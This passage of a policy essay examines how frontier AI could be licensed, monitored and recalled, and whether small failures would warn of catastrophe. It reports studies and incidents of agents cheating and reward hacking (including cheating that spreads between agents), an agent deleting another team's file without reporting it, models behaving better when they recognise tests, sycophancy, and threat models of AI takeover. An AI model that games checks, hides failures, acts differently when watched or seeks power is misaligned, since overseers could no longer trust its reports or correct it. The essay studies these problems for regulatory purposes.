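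A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025, adds something like a periodic review. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of its release. They update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. They also define points during development, such as reaching a certain amount of training or giving access to a wider group of users, at which they will test the model again.

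California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes both as transparency laws, and neither sets up an agency that approves models.

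Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that took part could deploy their models whatever the tests found. In October 2026 a draft leaked that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that the text should not have looked like a finished bill and that it would have overridden too many state laws, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

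| Law or proposal | What the developer must do before release | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | A Commission request, backed by fines |
| California and New York | Publish a framework and a report on the model | No approval to refuse; the state can penalise breaches |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in government testing | Failure to take part |
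| Anthropic's leaked draft | Undergo outside evaluation | The government proves imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Amodei's November outline | Pass through mandatory testing | The government finds an unacceptable risk, by a set procedure |
| OpenAI's shared checks | Show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold | The developer fails to show them |

The leaked draft would have recreated the problem at Davis-Besse, where officials believed they needed proof that they could get only by shutting the plant. A regulator would rarely have evidence of an imminent catastrophe from a model not yet in wide use. The proposal in the last row puts the burden of proof on the developer, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

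The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. A public affairs professor told Stanton to expect the party to try to regulate AI and the president to veto the legislation. OpenAI supports mandatory federal rules based on capability. It has also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessment and one on standards for AI auditors.

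### A confirmation plan for one model

Suppose a developer seeks approval for a hosted model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its performance confirmation plan might look like this, with invented limits:

| Prediction | Measurement | Limit | Action on a breach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gets round a restriction | People review 10,000 random tasks a day | 1 in 100,000 tasks | Suspend long tasks the same day | Companies monitor, but against no known public limit |
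| Tests before release predict failures in use | Failure rate in use divided by the rate in tests | 3 | Return to staff-only use and rebuild the tests | OpenAI paused a model on similar grounds |
| The model stays inside its training environment | Network monitors | Any contact with the internet | Stop the job automatically | In place at OpenAI |
| AI is not doubling the pace of research | Developer's estimate, checked by an outsider | An estimate of 1.5 | Bar the model from research until a new review | Anthropic has a threshold of 2; METR has checked it |
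| Customers use the model as its testers did | Task length and connected tools | 1 per cent of tasks outside the tested range | Cap use at the tested range | No known public limit |

By the zero-failure calculation used for canisters, the first measurement would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure, or 30 days at this pace, to give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If reviewers overlook half the failures, they need 60 days. A 14-day wait provides 140,000 tasks, which, if no failures are found, would show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 47,000. These figures assume that the tasks are typical and that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

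After those 14 days, the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. Even with no failures, the developer could not show that the model was within the limit. A regulator that had to show a breach with 95 per cent confidence would need at least five failures, because four could too easily be due to chance. With four or fewer failures, the model would therefore stay restricted if the burden was on the developer and go ahead if it was on the regulator.

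The limit on research acceleration is 1.5 rather than 2 because the measurement is imprecise. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 46 per cent chance that the true figure is 2 or more. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the developer would have to act at an estimate of about 1.5. When Anthropic publicly wrote "not yet by a factor of 2", it treated a reading close to 2 as though it were safely below 2.

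Several parts of this plan exist, but in different companies and mostly without numbers. Monitoring is also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. The main gap is the lack of an outside authority that receives the readings automatically and agrees to the limits before the model enters use. Without one, the developer decides whether a difference is significant, as DOE would have done at Yucca Mountain.

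### Can reviews keep up?

France took more than seven years to settle the common requirements for one series of reactors, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and their safety rules become outdated almost as fast. By August 2026, OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

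Changes in a model or its use should trigger these reviews, rather than the calendar. A regulator could require a review whenever a model gains a set amount of capability, gets new tools or reaches many more users. The EU code's testing points partly follow this approach. Reviewers could also assess containment, monitoring and security once for a whole family of models, much as the French regulator does for a series of reactors. They would still have to retest containment for each model, since a more capable one might escape an environment that held its predecessor.

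Rules can also slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled several delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Repeating Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. The company's one-off six-week delay in training its next model adds only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The estimates are very uncertain, but repeated waits plausibly have a larger effect because they delay each model's contribution to the next.

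The more basic difficulty is that each model differs from the last. A reactor's 40-year record describes the same plant, but a new model starts with no record, although it can build one quickly. If each stage may again cover three times as many tasks as all past operation, five clean stages would take a model from 10,000 tasks to about 10 million, and a popular model could complete each stage within days. But the prior confidence that multiple requires would be even harder to justify than for a self-driving car, and a large number of short tasks will not reveal faults that appear only in tasks lasting weeks.

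Customers find uses for a model that no reviewer considered. An approval could therefore cover a model for a range of uses, and the developer would need an amendment to go beyond that range. The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain similarly distinguished changes DOE could make by itself from changes that needed the NRC's consent. Use limits would work for a hosted model, whose provider can restrict task length and tools, but not for a model that anyone can download.

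*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a deeper objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies would continue much as before, but with the auditors' approval. The process would also focus on deployment, although thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it before then. Westover prefers limits that don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, such as a six-month wait before a model may do AI research, or a cap on the computing power spent on that research.

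This argument is persuasive about what a safety case can establish today. A confirmation plan helps with failures common enough to count, but a clean record is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. However, a fixed wait can work alongside safety cases. It would slow development while people learn to judge them, and the measurements taken during the wait would provide some of the evidence they need. Lifland, Westover's colleague at the AI Futures Project, also expects disputed judgements but still thinks governments should be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

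### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

The cost of a safety case depends only partly on the size of the company. A $50 million approval would add 0.5 per cent to the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, and 25 per cent to the budget of one that spends $200 million. Large companies can also help write the standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

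Thresholds reduce this problem. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A new company can therefore build a lot before it needs a compliance department. However, a very capable model from a small company would escape those duties. A waiting period may even favour smaller rivals, because it stops the leader from using its best model to extend its lead.

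Regulators' discretion is a greater danger than cost. Westover warns that regulators could favour particular companies if nobody can write down what a good safety case looks like. Amodei's June proposal would confine the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up those risks, and would include protection against political favouritism. Limits agreed in advance and published reasons would also help prevent favouritism, since a company that met the same limits as its rival could ask why it had been refused. Amodei also argues that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If approval did protect companies from lawsuits, a licence would be most valuable to those with the most to lose in court.

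## Withdrawing an AI model after release

The European Commission can ask a provider to recall an AI model, but whether the recall is possible depends on who holds the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

| | Who holds the weights | What full withdrawal requires | Could anyone confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider and any cloud companies that run it | The provider stops running it everywhere | Yes, by inspecting known servers |
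| Open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded it | Every holder deletes every copy and derived model | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and anyone the thief has supplied | Investigators find every copy before it spreads | No |

### Withdrawing a hosted model

The mildest step is to restrict the model by blocking some customers, disconnecting tools, filtering answers or changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). This is quick, but the fault stays in the weights. The provider can also roll back to an older version, which removes any fault that the update introduced. A rollback works only if the older version is sound and customers' software is still compatible with it. The most severe step is to switch the model off for everyone.

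Even then, the weights remain on the provider's disks. To withdraw a model completely, a regulator would also have to stop the provider's staff from using it and decide whether the provider should delete it. Deletion rules out later theft, but it also destroys evidence that investigators may need to work out what went wrong.

OpenAI used the first two steps in April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. On Thursday 24 April the company began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, which meant that it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version,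 which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A provider can therefore withdraw a faulty version from a very large service within about two days of recognising the fault. OpenAI did so under favourable conditions, since it wanted the rollback, had a usable older version, and acted before customers could build much on the new one.

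Detection worked less well. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The update did well in other tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had favoured agreeable answers. The trial had the same weakness, because its users were judging a fault that pleased them. A regulator that waited for complaints could miss such a fault too.

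### Users who wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Users protested, and the next day the company promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 12 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was back (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*).

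OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. On a service as large as ChatGPT, this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. According to OpenAI, the February retirement did not affect software developers who used the model through its programming interface, and business customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. The withdrawal from ChatGPT therefore took almost eight months from the first attempt.

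OpenAI's withdrawal was a commercial decision, and customers' wishes are a good reason to reverse such a decision. A safety order would have a stronger justification, but the same people would object to it. Some users are intensely attached to a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that admirers of Anthropic's retired Claude 3 held a funeral for it less than two weeks before GPT-5 appeared. Notice and a good substitute would reduce the resistance, although a regulator facing an urgent danger could not give much notice. Canada's parliament overruled its nuclear regulator when patients had no other source of isotopes, but OpenAI gave way within a day even though ChatGPT's users had a substitute from the start.

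### Copies, mirrors and derived models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and released the weights on 27 July. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Half an hour before the release, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting for it, and several hosting companies had the model working the same day, as 李 reports in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (2026). The head of one American start-up urged people to download it so that nobody could take it away from them, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”*.

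If a regulator ordered a recall, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, could delete its copy. That would stop new downloads from that site, but private copies and copies on other sites would remain. So would derived models, which people make by training the original further for a language or task, or by compressing it to run on a smaller computer. Both methods change the weights, so a search for the original files would miss these models.

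Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most widely downloaded family of open models. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from it by August 2026, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. If a recall order took 30 days to prepare, about 6,000 more derived models would appear in that time. Alibaba's own count of derived models is more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face also recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 (王, *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*, 2026).

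These totals cover more than 460 Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, uses downloads as its main sign of adoption. Downloads are a poor count of surviving copies, because automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly and people delete files they no longer need. The exact number hardly matters for a recall, since a model can spread again from one remaining copy.

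*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or repair safeguards. People who hold the weights can also train away the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### Stolen weights

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model can become close to an open-weight one without anyone's approval. At first there may be only one extra copy, which a fast investigation could in principle recover. But the developer may not notice the theft for some time, and a thief who returns a copy cannot prove that there are no others.

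Leaks have the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a file-sharing network.

A regulator that approves a hosted model because it can be switched off is relying on the provider to keep the weights secure. Protecting the weights is therefore a separate condition of the approval. If the provider can't meet that condition, the regulator should judge the model as if its weights were already public.

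### How much time a recall buys

Withdrawing one model matters less if another with the same abilities is freely available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general capability index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

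How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on hacking skills alone.

| What was compared | Date | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
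| General ability, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average for the year so far | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

Suppose a regulator discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model 60 days after release and has the model switched off. If an open-weight model reaches the same level on day 93, the recall restricts access to that capability for 33 days. If the open-weight model takes six months to catch up, the recall restricts access for about four months. If it catches up before the regulator's discovery, a recall may even make matters worse, because some users will move from a monitored service to unmonitored copies.

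This applies to dangerous abilities, but a recall is still worthwhile for a fault specific to one model, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which equally capable rivals may not share.

The estimates also show only when closed models reached the level of today's open ones, and AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026. However, Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, a regulator that examined models before release would have more time than the table suggests. AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A recall would also take the model away from these defenders, unless the regulator made an exception.

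### Partial remedies

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. K3's weights were released 11 days after the hosted service began, too soon for a lack of observed failures to rule out rare ones. Hosted use also shows only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and people can change a model they have downloaded. The most important tests before a weight release are therefore on versions that testers have deliberately altered, and outsiders need to run them while the results can still affect the release decision. AISI planned to test K3 once its weights were public, which was too late to affect that decision.

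Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the released model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

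Filters also mislabel some documents. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then delete those parameters. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard method for making models forget.

These are good results for safeguards that have to keep working without a provider. However, the models were small. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a regulator that wanted it would need a hold point at that stage, long before anyone asked to release the weights.

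Regulators could also act on hosting companies. K3 is easy to store but takes a lot of hardware to run, so many people will use it through a host, which can monitor customers or stop offering the model. This could affect a large share of use. In August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

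The hosts are in several countries, though, and smaller models don't need a host. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the leading model on a general index, and the best able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Restricting hosts might therefore delay wide access to a given ability by about a year, but it would do little to stop a well-funded group with its own machines.

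### The case for openness

No one can recall open weights once they are released, but this is also one of their main attractions. AISI acknowledges that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the model's admirers could have kept it. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private data to a provider, and researchers can study its internal workings, as some AISI staff do.

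Competition is another benefit of open weights. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Mozilla gives examples of models for people large companies have little reason to serve, such as speakers of te reo Māori. It also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, during the breach after which OpenAI rewrote its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told the outlet that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", arguing that attackers adapt faster than a hospital can.

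Supporters of openness also argue that only the added risk counts: the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This is the right comparison for a single release. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Measuring the added risk would require knowing what the same attack cost without GLM-5.3.

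The argument is weaker for a series of releases, because each one raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each make a type of attack 5 per cent easier, together they make it 63 per cent easier (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). EPA faced a similar problem when it judged changes to WIPP one at a time. A regulator could compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest model, and require stronger evidence as the total increase grew. It would have to do this before each release, because it could not withdraw the model afterwards.

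### What a switch-off leaves behind

A hosted model that works as an agent may have sent messages, changed software or spent money, and switching it off does not undo these actions. Stopping it abruptly can also cause damage, for example if it is halfway through moving a company's records. The provider therefore needs logs of what each agent did and a procedure for ending tasks safely, which the provider can bypass in an emergency.

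The model's output also remains in documents, programs and the training data of other models. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, so a subtle fault in one model can pass to its successors and stay in use after the first model is withdrawn. A regulator could require developers to record which models were used to produce each new one, much as Finland requires Posiva to preserve its repository data. The regulator could then at least identify which other models to re-examine.

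Users' habits also carry over. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By 2025, the company had also noticed many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year before. Suddenly withdrawing a model could itself harm people who rely on it in this way, so the provider should plan support for them before it has to switch the model off.

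## Whether serious AI failures would be preceded by smaller ones

A regulator can order a provider to switch off a hosted model only after something has revealed a fault. Staged approval therefore assumes that faults will first cause survivable failures, early enough for someone to act. A smaller failure is a warning only if it reveals the same fault that could later do serious harm. The cracked nozzles at Oconee gave such a warning about Davis-Besse. The truck fire at WIPP, nine days before the drum burst, exposed poor maintenance but revealed nothing about what was in the drums.

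### How often a warning would come in time

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what this assumption depends on. Suppose a fault causes severe failures at random, at an average rate *s* of 0.1 a year, and warning failures at a rate *w* of 10 a year. People detect a share *d* of the warnings, here half. They then need *R* years to remove the fault. The chance that they finish before a severe failure happens is

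*P = wd / (wd + s) × e^(−sR)*

The fraction is the chance that a detected warning comes before any severe failure: 5/5.1, or about 98 per cent. The exponential term is the chance that no severe failure happens during the response. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Caught with a six-month response | Caught with a four-year response |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 93% | 66% |
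| People detect one warning in ten | 86% | 61% |
| The severe rate doubles every year | 91% | 8% |
| Warnings fall to one every ten years | 32% | 22% |
| Warnings stop | 0% | 0% |

When there are many warnings, people can miss most of them and still catch the fault in time. Responding slowly is more dangerous than missing warnings, especially if new models keep raising the rate of severe failures. A four-year response is not slow by nuclear standards, since EDF has until 2040 to finish the equipment that ASN ordered after Fukushima.

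The results are worst when warnings are rare or absent, and a regulator may not know whether it faces such a fault. If there is a one in four chance that the fault gives no warnings, a six-month response catches about 70 per cent of cases, and better detection can barely raise that share.

A sudden stop in warnings is also hard to interpret. At an average of five detected warnings a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, so a year without warnings is good evidence that something has changed. The developer may have removed the fault, or the model may now fail where nobody is looking or have learned to conceal its failures. The absence of warnings does not show which of these happened.

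### The case for gradual failure

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there is a good chance powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. Christiano also accepts that there may be no "fire alarm" that persuades everyone of the danger beforehand.

People disagree about how much they can learn before an AI failure would be irreversible. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that collects objections on this point, quotes Christiano's complaint that people confuse two claims. The first is that alignment must work on the first critical try, meaning the first occasion when failure would be irreversible. The second is that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects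 experiments and trial and error to reveal a lot about what works. In the same essay, Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to correct them.

This is also the reasoning behind iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models to more and more people to learn from failures while they are small. For example, the staff-only trial of its long-horizon model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed.

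Reports from users suggest that small failures are far more common than large ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated about 79 per cent of them negligible or minor, 17 per cent significant and 3.4 per cent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That is about 29 less serious incidents for each severe one. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance. The ratio also doesn't show whether the small incidents came first or had the same causes as the severe ones.

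### The case that the last step is different

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the opposing case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI's behaviour before it could overpower people does not predict its behaviour afterwards. People can observe and correct its failures while it is weak, but once it is strong enough to overpower them, it has options that it never had in any test, and a failure may leave nobody able to correct it.

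The argument applies even if the AI is not deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave. A system might behave well because it has never been able to do otherwise, and neither the system nor its developers would know what it would do with more power. Repository engineers have a similar difficulty with processes that have not begun, although frozen clay in a laboratory resembles frozen clay at Forsmark much more closely than a weak AI resembles a strong one.

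Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) allows that people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. It compares the problem to early neural networks, whose designers used a complicated component for decades before discovering that a much simpler one worked better. Yudkowsky expects engineers to be relying on similarly complicated, fragile methods on the first critical try.

In a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky describes a gap between failures that people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Even if AI crosses that gap gradually, people still have to generalise from one side to the other. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says progress could be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jump.

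### Four kinds of first critical try

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, separates several versions of the claim. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties it to the moment when AI systems first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they try. That could happen in four ways, with different prospects for a warning:

| Kind of advantage | How humans could lose control | Would smaller failures probably come first? |
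|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Least likely, since its first attempt could be its last |
| Coordinated | A group of agents could take over by working together | Possibly, if people can read the agents' messages or a smaller group fails |
| Correlated, short-term | Many agents seek power at about the same time without any plan | Some, but perhaps too close together to allow a response |
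| Correlated, long-term | The same happens over a long period | Most likely, as cases accumulate |

The last column follows from the definitions and is not Carlsmith's. It suggests that a regulator relying on warnings has a strong reason to prevent any single system from gaining a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith also recommends this and thinks it may be achievable, but the other kinds seem harder to him to avoid if superhuman agents work throughout the economy.

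Carlsmith also points out that a first critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, and that people sometimes get complex technical projects right the first time. The moon landing engineers did so by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real mission. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that such practice may not be possible.

### Replies from critics of the book

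Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Their book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak thinks experience with AI so far does not support this comparison.

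This criticism of the choice of examples is fair, but Barak's experience comes entirely from rungs below the top, and a ladder that explodes only at the top would feel the same until then. Equally, if good behaviour is compatible with disaster, it cannot confirm the theory that disaster is coming, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other reasons for expecting it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics accuse of endangering the world, write that a book with such a title ought to be filled with evidence. A review in Lawfare finds the thesis unproven and lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

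The dispute is about what controls an AI's behaviour. If behaviour depends on habits formed in training, those habits should appear in minor tasks too, and each model should be a reasonable guide to the next. If it depends on whether the system expects to succeed, it could change abruptly at a level of capability that no earlier model reached. Tests run before such a change can prove only a limited amount about behaviour after it, as with zero-failure statistics for rare faults, but this limit does not show that failure is likely.

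### Cheating as a warning

Recent evidence shows that current models misbehave in ways people can observe. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

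| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the case for counting such small offences: a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when the stakes are higher. Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, would supply plenty of warnings, since a million tasks a day would produce 8,000 instances of cheating. However, models may cheat less often on real tasks than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

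The amount of cheating detected depends on how closely people look for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, and auditors checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as finding the answer online. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successes. Those audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a more than tenfold difference suggests that they missed a lot of cheating.

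The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating overall from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test equipment, so a developer who counted only web searches would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.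 In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the others.

These results support the idea that a habit shown in one task carries over to another, which must be true if regulators are to use minor cheating as a warning. They also undermine the calculation above, which treats failures as independent. A fault that spreads between agents could be rare in tests of single agents and then appear in hundreds of them at once, much like Carlsmith's short-term correlated case. A detected cheat can itself spread the fault if other agents can see it.

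### Models that recognise tests

Tests give useful warnings only if a model behaves the same way outside them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen example of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Both the models and the humans distinguished tests from real use better in agents' tasks than in ordinary chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

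Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that the more aware the model was, the less often it broke rules covertly. Training probably fixed some of the problem, but part of the improvement may occur only when the model thinks it is being tested.

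Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones are probably better at telling the difference, which makes the very low cheating rates of late 2026 harder to interpret. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The reported problems were more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent.

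The shelving is good evidence for staged approval, since tests revealed a fault before release and the developer acted on it. The later score probably reflects a real improvement, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers cannot easily train on them. But a model could still detect that it is being tested. A stronger check would compare the rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real work.

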